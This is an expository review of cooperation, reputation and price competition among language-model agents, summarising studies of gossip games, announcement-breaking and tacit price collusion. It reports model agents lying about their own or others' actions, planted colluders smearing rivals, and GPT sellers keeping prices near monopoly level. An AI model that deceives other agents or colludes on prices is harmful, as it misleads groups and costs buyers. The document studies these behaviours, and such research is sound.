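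In a collective-risk game, members contribute to a common account over several rounds, and if the total misses a target, everyone may lose what they have kept. If members always cooperated and never adapted their play, false reports would do no harm because nobody would retaliate, but a failed contribution could make the group miss its target. Suppose five players each contribute 2 points a round for ten rounds to reach a target of 100. If each contribution has a 1% chance of failing, at least one fails in 39% of games, and a group that never adapts misses the target. When only one fails, an extra contribution of 2 points would have met it.

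## Reputation and gossip in place of direct observation

The strategies described so far only work if the same two players meet again. Someone who hires a removal firm once can't retaliate later, and neither can a software agent that buys from a seller only once. They rely on references and reviews instead. If a defector's future partners hear what happened, they can punish the defector in the victim's place.

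Researchers study reputation and gossip with the *donation game*, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player's score changes. With c = 1 and b = 5, each donation adds 4 points to the group's total but costs the donor 1. If two players choose at the same time whether to donate to each other, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in the donation game depends on *indirect reciprocity*, helping people who have helped others.

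### Who learns of a refusal

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a donation game in which no pair meets twice and each player alternates between giving and receiving. Players value points in the next round at γ times points now, so γ does the work of δ in the earlier calculations. The paper compares three conditions:

- Private monitoring: only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did.
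- Perfect public monitoring: everyone sees it.
- Gossip: only the pair sees it, but the recipient then sends a message about the donor to the whole group.

With private monitoring, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. The recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else knows what happened, so giving lowers the donor's payoff by c without changing how anyone treats the donor later. Defection is also the only equilibrium in all three conditions if everyone knows which round is the last.

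Suppose there is a public record, and everyone gives until someone refuses, after which nobody gives. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after, and so on, which is worth −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …, or (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). Refusing earns nothing now or later, so giving is at least as good if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 when c = 1 and b = 5. This rule is Grim applied to a whole group, so it would work badly when there are errors. If 1% of intended donations failed, a group would get through 36 rounds without a failure only 70% of the time.

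Truthful gossip gives the same threshold, because the messages contain the same information as the record. Here Zhu and colleagues use a more targeted rule, under which donors permanently refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting. Their proof has a gap, because a truthful recipient would also report a donor who refused to give to a reported defector. A selfish donor would rather give to the defector and lose 1 point than lose a good reputation worth far more, so the defector would not be excluded. The group can close this gap by excusing refusals to help a known defector, but then it has to judge reports as well as pass them on.

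### Model agents with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in groups of nine copies. Each game lasted 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once and for each agent to make four decisions as donor. The prompt described the game as endless, with γ set at 0.99, and the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the gossip condition, the recipient picked one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short public message. The researchers added no errors, so any noise came from the models' own messages.

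The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the donor gave, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from a variant in which donors could also publish a report on their own action.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip and donors' own reports | Own reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, direct answers | 0 | 94 | 27 | 73 | 88 |
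| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 50 | 71 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 1 | 94 | 97 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 52 | 22 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 4 | 0 | 36 |

Gossip increased giving in every model. At γ = 0.1, where giving is never in an agent's interest, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini almost stopped giving, which suggests that they had been giving for the sake of their reputation. GPT-4o mini still gave every time, and it gave 96% of the time when the prompt said that the game would end after round 36, so its cooperation seems to depend on the presence of messages and hardly at all on incentives. Reasoning models free-rode in the public goods game described earlier, but here two of them cooperated almost perfectly once cooperation was in their interest.

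Some of the averages combine very different runs. Qwen3's 69% has a standard error of 24 points, about what a mix of fully cooperative games and complete failures would produce. Both outcomes are equilibria, and gossip doesn't determine which one a group reaches. Results also changed with the form of the game. When both players in a pair chose at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated 17% of the time with gossip, while DeepSeek's reasoning mode stayed at 100%.

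In a simulated market, six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers posted reviews. DeepSeek's reasoning mode supplied high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. GPT-4o mini's rate rose only from 0% to 13%.

### Scores or sentences

RepuNet, a 2025 system by Ren and colleagues, gives model agents explicit reputation scores. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agents update these scores from their own encounters and from gossip, and use them to decide which connections to keep. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so its results don't show that selfish agents would build a working reputation system on their own.

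Zhu and colleagues also replaced the agents' messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt didn't explain the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%, and Kimi K2's from 73% to 3%. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini returned to 99% and Kimi K2 to 56%. They conclude that digits can't replace open-ended messages, because four models still cooperated less with the explained digits. But none of those four gaps is larger than about 1.2 standard errors, so the evidence that agents need sentences is much weaker than the evidence that they need a shared meaning.

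### When reports are false

Under the rule that excludes reported defectors, recipients gain nothing from either lying or telling the truth, because the report affects only a donor they will never meet again. Under the group-wide rule, a recipient would rather hide a refusal, since reporting it would end the donations the recipient expects later. Dvorak and Fehrler ran into the same difficulty with private signals, where players report truthfully only if they earn the same either way.

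False reports weaken the incentive to give in proportion to their frequency. Suppose that donors help anyone if the latest report about them was good, and that recipients describe a share x of donations as refusals and a share y of refusals as donations. Giving then raises a donor's chance of receiving help in the next round by 1 − x − y, so it is worthwhile only if γ is at least c/(b(1 − x − y)). With 10% false reports in each direction, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If every recipient praises every donor, or every recipient complains, giving does not change a donor's chance of receiving help, so donors have no incentive to cooperate.

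Some of the models sent false reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Qwen3 accused a donor of defecting when the donor had given, and urged others to withhold help. Such messages mislead the whole group, as a leader's false harvest report does, whether the model lied or misread the round.

Zhu and colleagues also planted two colluders who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the colluders. If these groups also had nine members, at most one of the four reports on each colluder could have come from its accomplice, so a larger group of colluders might do better.

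Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. Llama 4 Maverick gave in 15% of rounds, down from 94%. Its reports were true in 15% of rounds, as they would be if it had always claimed to give. In one example, Qwen3 expected the recipient to contradict its false claim but reasoned that others would not know whom to believe.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents' statements about themselves can be trusted in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing a move to the group, and then chose their actual moves. The agents announced their own next moves rather than gossiping about others, but the design allows a direct comparison of plan, statement and act. The table shows the games in which single-model groups broke the smallest and largest shares of their announcements.

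| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (group reward equals the lowest effort) | 62% (one member must pay or all lose) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (group reward equals the lowest effort) | 97% (diners split the bill equally) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (shared fishing lake) | 99% (a bar that is fun only if under half attend) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. An agent's good record in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, which is a problem for any reputation carried from one task to another.

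Breaking an announcement does not always harm others. In the bill-splitting game, Llama's agents broke 98% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left the group better off. GPT-5.2's agents broke 97% of theirs and ordered the expensive meal. A reputation score based on kept promises would be nearly the same for both groups. Anyone who had learned to reverse the Llama agents' announcements could also predict their orders, whereas the announcements of an agent that breaks its word half the time don't help others predict what it will order.

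Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the bill-splitting game, 6% in the second, and 12–28% after that. But when Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### Judging someone who refuses to help a defector

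Even a truthful report can be ambiguous. If Ann refuses to help Bob, who has a bad reputation, she may be selfish or she may be punishing him. Pires, Samson and colleagues tested how 21 models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge such cases, using 43,200 prompts (*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, 2025). Each prompt named a donor and a recipient, stated the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, and said whether the donor had helped. The model then had to call the donor good or bad.

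Nearly all the models approved of helping a person in good standing and disapproved of refusing one. They disagreed about recipients in bad standing. The possible answers correspond to four social norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity. The researchers simulated each norm in a population of 100 players. Each player always gave, never gave, or gave only to people they considered good, and tended to copy players with higher earnings. Intended donations failed 1% of the time, and observers recorded the wrong verdict (an *assessment error*) 1% of the time. The last column shows how often donors gave when everyone shared the same opinions and b was five times c.

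| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Nearest models | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 75% |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-3.5 Mini | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Gemma 2 27B, in part | 24% |

The cooperation figures are for the pure norms, and models whose judgments only approximate a norm can produce less cooperation. GPT-4o approved of 20% of refusals to help a *good* recipient, and cooperation under its norm was low. Llama 2 7B approved of 85% of such refusals, and cooperation failed completely. No model played in the simulated games. Pires and colleagues assumed that people would adopt a model's verdicts as their own, so the results measure how the norms perform under noise, not how model agents behave.

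The ranking changes when players keep private opinions and don't gossip. Cooperation then collapses under almost every norm, including Llama 3.3's, which did best with shared opinions. Only norms close to Image Score keep it at a moderate level. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, and Carl thinks Bob is bad while Dora thinks he is good. Under Stern Judging, Carl approves of Ann and Dora condemns her, so their disagreement about Bob makes them disagree about Ann too. Under Image Score, both condemn her, because Bob's reputation doesn't matter.

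Gossip reduces these disagreements. In each exchange in the simulation, a randomly chosen player adopts another player's opinion. After an average of one exchange per player, 37% of the disagreements remain, and after an average of three, 5% remain. The next table applies the paper's equations and error rates to a population whose members use Stern Judging and give only to people they consider good, plus one player who never gives.

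| Gossip exchanges per player | Share of the group that considers a typical player good | Share that considers the defector good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 94% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 3% |

Without gossip, each error creates disagreements that multiply until every player is effectively as likely to be thought good as bad. The defector then receives as much help as anyone else and keeps what others give up to help. One gossip exchange per player is enough to distinguish the defector from the rest. But gossip brings opinions into agreement whether or not they are accurate. In these equations, half of the disagreements it settles end with both players thinking the person bad, whatever that person did.

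Which norm works best depends on how well information spreads, and a developer may not get the right one by asking a model to maximise cooperation. When Pires and colleagues told four models that this was the goal, all four moved towards Image Score, which is the most robust norm when opinions are private but achieves only about half the cooperation of Stern Judging when opinions are shared.

### A record without names

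*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and added no errors. In one experiment, a model played a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger whose public score, from −5 to +5, added up the stranger's recent cooperations and defections. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and the two conventional models 37 points more often. Telling a model that its own choice would go on a public record raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. The score is a form of Image Score, so it would not distinguish a player who had punished defectors from one who had exploited cooperators.

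In another experiment, five copies of a model played each other in ten-round matches over several episodes, without knowing which copy they were facing. The paper says agents received anonymous totals from earlier episodes, but its published prompt shows each agent the round-by-round moves from its own past matches, without the partners' names. Either way, an agent could learn how often members of the group defected, but not whether its current partner had. An agent that responded by defecting more would therefore punish its next partner regardless of that partner's past moves.

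In some groups, Jung and colleagues told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators" who treat occasional defections as noise or mistakes. The table shows how much this changed cooperation among the other three agents.

| Model | Change in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 |

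Two of the reasoning models cooperated more when the agents around them were more cooperative, while both conventional models cooperated less. The agents couldn't recognise a resilient cooperator from one match to the next, so they could respond only to the general level of cooperation and the moves in the current match.

The resilient agents were also less steadfast than their instructions suggest. They cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups where all five agents had the instruction, by 4 points for Qwen3 and 24 for Gemma. The other agents defected by choice, whereas the prompt had told the resilient agents to expect accidental defections.

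## Price competition between sellers run by models

Two shops that sell similar goods face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can win the other's customers by charging less. Cooperation here harms people outside the game, because buyers pay more and some stop buying. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

Three recent studies of language models use the same simulated market, in which each unit costs the seller 1. Two sellers who each maximised their immediate profit would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge about 1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per period, with the row seller's profit first:

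| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

At the monopoly price, buyers pay 31% more than at the competitive price and buy 23% less. The most profitable way to undercut a seller who charges 1.92 is to charge 1.66, which earns 41.2 for one period. If the other seller saw the cut and charged 1.47 forever afterwards, undercutting would not pay as long as δ was at least about 0.39.

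### Price wars that nobody started

The threat to punish a price cut depends on rivals seeing the cut. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that choose how much to produce but can't see their rivals' output. The firms see only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. This is public monitoring, and a low price could mean either weak demand or a rival's secret extra output.

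In their equilibrium, the firms restrict output to keep the price up. If the price falls below a set trigger, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. Then they restrict output again.

A simplified example with the profits above shows how long a price war must last to deter undercutting. Suppose that sellers can't see each other's prices, but both see a public market report. The report is bad in 10% of periods when both charge 1.92 and in 50% when one undercuts. A bad report starts a price war at 1.47. Undercutting immediately gains a seller 7.4. If sellers value future profits almost as much as current ones, the extra risk of a one-period war costs them only about 4.2, so they would undercut. The extra risk of a two-period war costs about 7.6, which is just enough to deter them. Sellers who never undercut then spend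 a sixth of their time in price wars and earn an average of 31.8 a period. Ten-period wars would also deter undercutting, but the sellers would spend half their time in them and earn 28.0.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms start price wars anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. Once a war has begun, competing is each firm's best reply to the others. Each war has a fixed length, and firms don't respond to low prices during it, which prevents the cycle of alternating retaliation that traps two tit-for-tat players.

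Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which ordinary bad luck has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war each week. If each war lasts ten weeks, the firms have about one a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Recurring price wars can therefore be a sign that a cartel is working, although observers have often taken them as evidence that it is failing.

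*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested this theory experimentally and found that monitoring was a key factor in collusion, but the behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

### GPT-4 sellers and two wordings

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two instances of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods. Monitoring was perfect, since each seller saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The sellers knew their costs but not the demand formula. Their prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a program.

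The experiment compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first ended with an instruction to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

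Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 sellers whether undercutting usually sells more, and the sellers answered yes 20 times out of 20 with each prompt. The second version therefore gave GPT-4 no new information. The sentence seems to have worked by drawing attention to undercutting.

Fish and colleagues also rewrote the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. In theory it should have fallen, because sellers who care less about the future should worry less about the threat of a price war. The sellers' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before, perhaps because the instruction made them think about the future.

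When one seller had the first prompt and the other had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the first prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, though it charged less than it did when both sellers had the first prompt.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits 27.2. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every period would have earned 32.5, so prices must have varied considerably between the sellers, over time or between runs.

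The result is weaker in some other models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with both prices visible. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and in 29% with the second.

### Evidence that sellers feared price wars

GPT-4's written plans contained 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues compared these 239 sentences with reference phrases about avoiding or starting a price war, and 221 were closer to the phrases about avoiding one. About 60% of the 239 came from sellers given the first prompt, which produced the higher prices.

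This shows only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the plans directly. They rewound each run to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence advising against a price war, erased its other notes and asked for a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. The rise was 0.058 for sellers with the second prompt and 0.020 for those with the first, which may already have tended to avoid price wars. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results.

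The experiment shows that GPT-4 acted on worry about price wars when it appeared in its plans, but not how much that worry contributed to the high prices. The price rise of 0.039 covers about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, and fewer than 0.3% of sentences mentioned price wars. The researchers also measured only the next price, so they could not tell whether the effect would grow if the plan stayed in place.

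### Which differences between sellers lower prices

Fish and colleagues gave both sellers the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers differ, mostly using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each seller saw its own results and, except in one condition, its rivals' prices for up to 100 past rounds. The prompt stated how much to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

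| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 | +10% |
| Two patient, one of which can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | +7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | +2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | +8% |
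| Two patient, one using a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 1.47 | +21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns prices by trial and error. The Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable, and the two never settled on a common price.

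Keppo and colleagues report smaller differences from the competitive price than the table does for three, four and five sellers (36%, 11% and 3%), because they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the table uses the correct price for each group, calculated from the demand formula. By that comparison, five sellers stayed well above the competitive price. Their true average was probably higher still, because the paper reports only the lowest final-round price for groups that never settled on a common price. The same applies to the two Q-learning rows. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three shops would charge, although sellers might also agree on 2.00 because it is a round number.

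The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. This gap fell to 42% when one couldn't see the other's prices and to 36% when one was short-sighted. But the patient pair's average price of 2.31 is far above the monopoly price, and two sellers who both charged it would earn 23.9 a period, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn at the competitive price. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, so close to cost that either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price. GPT-5-mini's prices therefore partly reflect poor pricing, and a larger gap from the competitive price does not always mean more successful collusion.

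### When one seller cannot see the other's prices

Only one condition in these studies hides any prices. Keppo and colleagues' theoretical model predicts that hiding prices makes collusion harder, because a seller who may go unnoticed has more reason to undercut. If g is the immediate gain from undercutting, L is the profit lost in each round of a permanent price war, and ρ is the chance that the rival notices, then undercutting is unprofitable when δ is at least g/(g + ρL). With the profits above, g is 7.4 and L is 11.5. The threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. At δ = 0.95, the threat of a price war deters undercutting even if the rival notices only about 4% of cuts. The formula explains the direction of the effect, but a fall from 22% to 7% suggests that the seller without price data hardly monitored its rival.

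One run fits this explanation. The seller without price data settled at 1.60 and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and later cut its price to 1.55 as a test. According to the demand formula, that cut reduced the first seller's sales by about 9%, but the first seller did not react.

The missing information differed from the noise in Green and Porter's market because demand had no random component. If a seller kept its price the same and its sales fell, the rival must have cut its price. The seller's own sales record therefore contained evidence of the cut, although the seller knew neither the demand formula nor that demand was fixed. The theoretical model also leaves out false alarms, so a price war can start only after a real cut. Neither the model nor the experiment can therefore show whether sellers would start price wars when their sales fell by chance.

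Fish and colleagues tested random demand and told the sellers that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices stayed above the competitive level. But both sellers could still see each other's prices, so they never had to guess why sales had fallen. The random changes were also small, moving a seller's sales at the monopoly price by about 5%, while a rival's price cut to 1.66 would reduce those sales by about 40%. A proper test of Green and Porter's argument would hide the prices and make demand vary enough to disguise a price cut.

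### How sellers respond to price cuts

None of these studies forced a seller to cut its price and then watched the response. Fish and colleagues instead used periods 101 to 300 to estimate how each GPT-4 seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. Garra made the same estimates for DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model and prompt | Effect of own last price | Effect of rival's last price |
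|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

If a rival cuts its price by 10 cents for one period, a GPT-4 seller with the first prompt lowers its own by about 1 cent. The response halves in each later period and has almost disappeared after four periods. With the second prompt, the response is about a fifth of a cent. DeepSeek's first response is similar in size, but it takes about eight periods to halve with the first prompt and four with the second. Garra cautions that DeepSeek's prices had largely settled by period 101, which may make them look more persistent than they would be after a real disturbance.

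Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with rewards and punishments, but a seller that was not trying to punish its rival would also lower its price after the rival's cut. In this market, the price that maximises immediate profit falls by about 4 cents for every 10 cents the rival cuts. GPT-4 responded much less than that, even to a lasting cut. With the first prompt, it would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents for every 10. A rival who moved from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would then earn about 39 a period, up from 33.7, so retaliation this mild would not deter undercutting. However, the estimates come mostly from small price changes, and GPT-4 might respond more strongly to a large cut.

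The estimates also can't show whether sellers forgive, because the method assumes that every disturbance fades and the price returns to its average for that run. It would miss a permanent price war.

Example runs from Keppo and colleagues suggest that sellers adapt to a lower price without starting a price war, though the study did not estimate responses. A patient seller facing a short-sighted one settled at about 1.65, while its rival stayed near 1.60. The patient seller neither punished its rival nor returned to the 1.80 that two patient sellers charge. In the run with models of different sizes, the larger model began charging 1.75 while the smaller one charged about 1.80. The smaller model tolerated this, although matching the lower price would have raised its profit from about 30.0 to 31.7 a period. Prices stayed high in that run because the smaller seller was lenient, whereas Green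 and Porter's firms keep prices high by retaliating.

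## Copies, mixtures and large groups of models

The sellers in the pricing experiments faced a dilemma because each kept its own profit. Many systems built from several model instances don't give each instance its own payoff. For example, if five instances work on one job and only the finished job counts, none of them gains by exploiting another.

A dilemma arises when the instances work for different people, or when each has its own score or budget. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on requests. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can helps its own user, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. A company can also create a dilemma among its own agents by grading each one on the tasks it finishes while they all share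 one computing budget.

### What noise costs a team

Suppose two instances play the repeated prisoner's dilemma but care only about their joint total. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 points a round to the pair, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is always best and there is nobody to deter, so teammates should never retaliate. In the six-round example with one misfire, two tit-for-tat players earn 31 points between them and two tit-for-two-tats players earn 35, out of a possible 36. The misfire lowers the total by 1 point, and tit-for-tat's retaliation lowers it by another 4.

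Noise also hurts a team by making it harder for its members to coordinate. If two instances divide up a shared task list and each independently misreads it 10% of the time, exactly one of them has it wrong in 18% of rounds. They may then do one task twice and leave another undone. A better list or a second look at it can fix this without any threats.

In self-play experiments, each copy usually has instructions to maximise its own points. The results therefore apply to copies with separate interests, such as two customers' assistants that run on the same model.

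### Copies that know they are alike

The usual argument for defecting in a single round assumes that the other player's choice is independent of one's own. That assumption may fail for two copies of a model, since whatever leads one to cooperate probably leads the other to cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, one's own choice counts as evidence about the other player's, while under causal decision theory the link matters only if one choice causes the other.

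In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each model that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100%, and asked for a move in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%.

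Six of the nine models nearly followed this rule. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached some point between 60% and 80%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit a cooperator gives the other player, the formula's threshold fell to 20% or lower, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the reported similarity reached 10–30%. The models usually justified cooperating by the points they expected to earn themselves, and seldom by the group's welfare.

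The other three models did not follow the rule. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that two identical players would both see that defection has the higher payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of answers at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Each figure is based on ten answers, so small differences between models mean little.

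The models cooperated much less in a three-player public goods game. Claude stopped cooperating, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above. Kundu and colleagues point out that with 50% similarity to each partner, the chance that both partners cooperate is only 25%. But each partner's contribution adds to the payoff separately in this game, so the threshold for cooperation to earn more expected points is still 50%. The incentives were no weaker, so the drop must come from how the models reason about groups.

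The models also relied too readily on the similarity score. Kundu and colleagues told them which test the score came from, but it hardly mattered whether the test covered moral dilemmas, personality or expert knowledge. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores described as based on random coin tosses. When the models judged similarity themselves after reading another model's answers and reasoning, they nearly always rated it high. On a hard expert exam, where the models' answers differed widely, scores based on those answers led to almost universal defection and an average of 1.02 points, while scores based on the models' own judgments led to an average of 1.62. An agent trying to exploit others could benefit from an inflated similarity score.

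These games had one round and no errors, so they don't show how copies respond to a defection. In principle, an agent that knows its partner is similar has a good reason to be lenient. Suppose an agent always intends to cooperate, its partner intends the same with 95% probability, and errors flip 10% of moves. If the partner defects, there is about a 68% chance that the defection was an accident. If the partner shares the agent's intention with only 60% probability, that chance is 14%.

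### When copies misread the same entry

Copies may also make the same mistakes, because they have the same training and the same weaknesses in reading a long or ambiguous record. At temperature zero, two copies given identical text will nearly always read it the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar errors even among models from different companies.

Two copies that misread a shared log in the same way still agree about what happened, so neither retaliates for something the other never saw. Their misreadings act like a public signal instead of two private ones. But shared mistakes also make copies bad at catching one another's errors. If three readers each misread 10% of entries independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time.

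In a two-player game, the copies read slightly different texts, because each prompt describes the game from one player's side. A defection that one copy reads as "you defected" appears to the other as "the other player defected", so one copy may misread a round that the other reads correctly. Kundu and colleagues could not test whether copies make the same errors, because their games had no record to misread. Fontana and colleagues quizzed models about the game log, but only one model at a time. A direct test would give two copies the same record, each written from its own player's side, and count how often both get the same round wrong.

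### Partners from different companies

Most agents will also meet models unlike themselves. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against one another and against simple programs. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and reasoned about opponents, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

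Cooperation rates also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, they fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models, they rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. This holds best for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fall between 69% and 72%. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, with the larger GPT-5.4 back up at 48.4%, so knowing that a partner comes from OpenAI does little to predict how it will play.

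Models with similar overall rates can differ in when they defect. In ten-round games with a known end, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. A pair of these two would often look stable until the last round, when Gemini would defect and might score 5 points while Claude got nothing.

Affonso's games had no misfires. To see how errors would affect a mixed pair, we can match two of the simple strategies from earlier, generous tit-for-tat and the memory-one form of Grim, and let 1% of moves misfire. Two generous players earn 2.97 points a round each. When a generous player meets Grim, the generous player earns 1.03 and Grim earns 2.45, because Grim stops cooperating after the first misfire while the generous player still cooperates a third of the time. Leniency restores cooperation only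 if the partner also starts cooperating again. A developer who tested a lenient model only against copies of itself would not see this loss.

### Rules that keep mixed groups cooperating

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of making cooperation pay in mixed groups. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game in every possible combination, under these conditions:

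- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, and each player sees the new partner's recent rounds. In an extended version, players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- Mediator: players can let a program with published rules choose for them, and its choice can depend on who else has done so.
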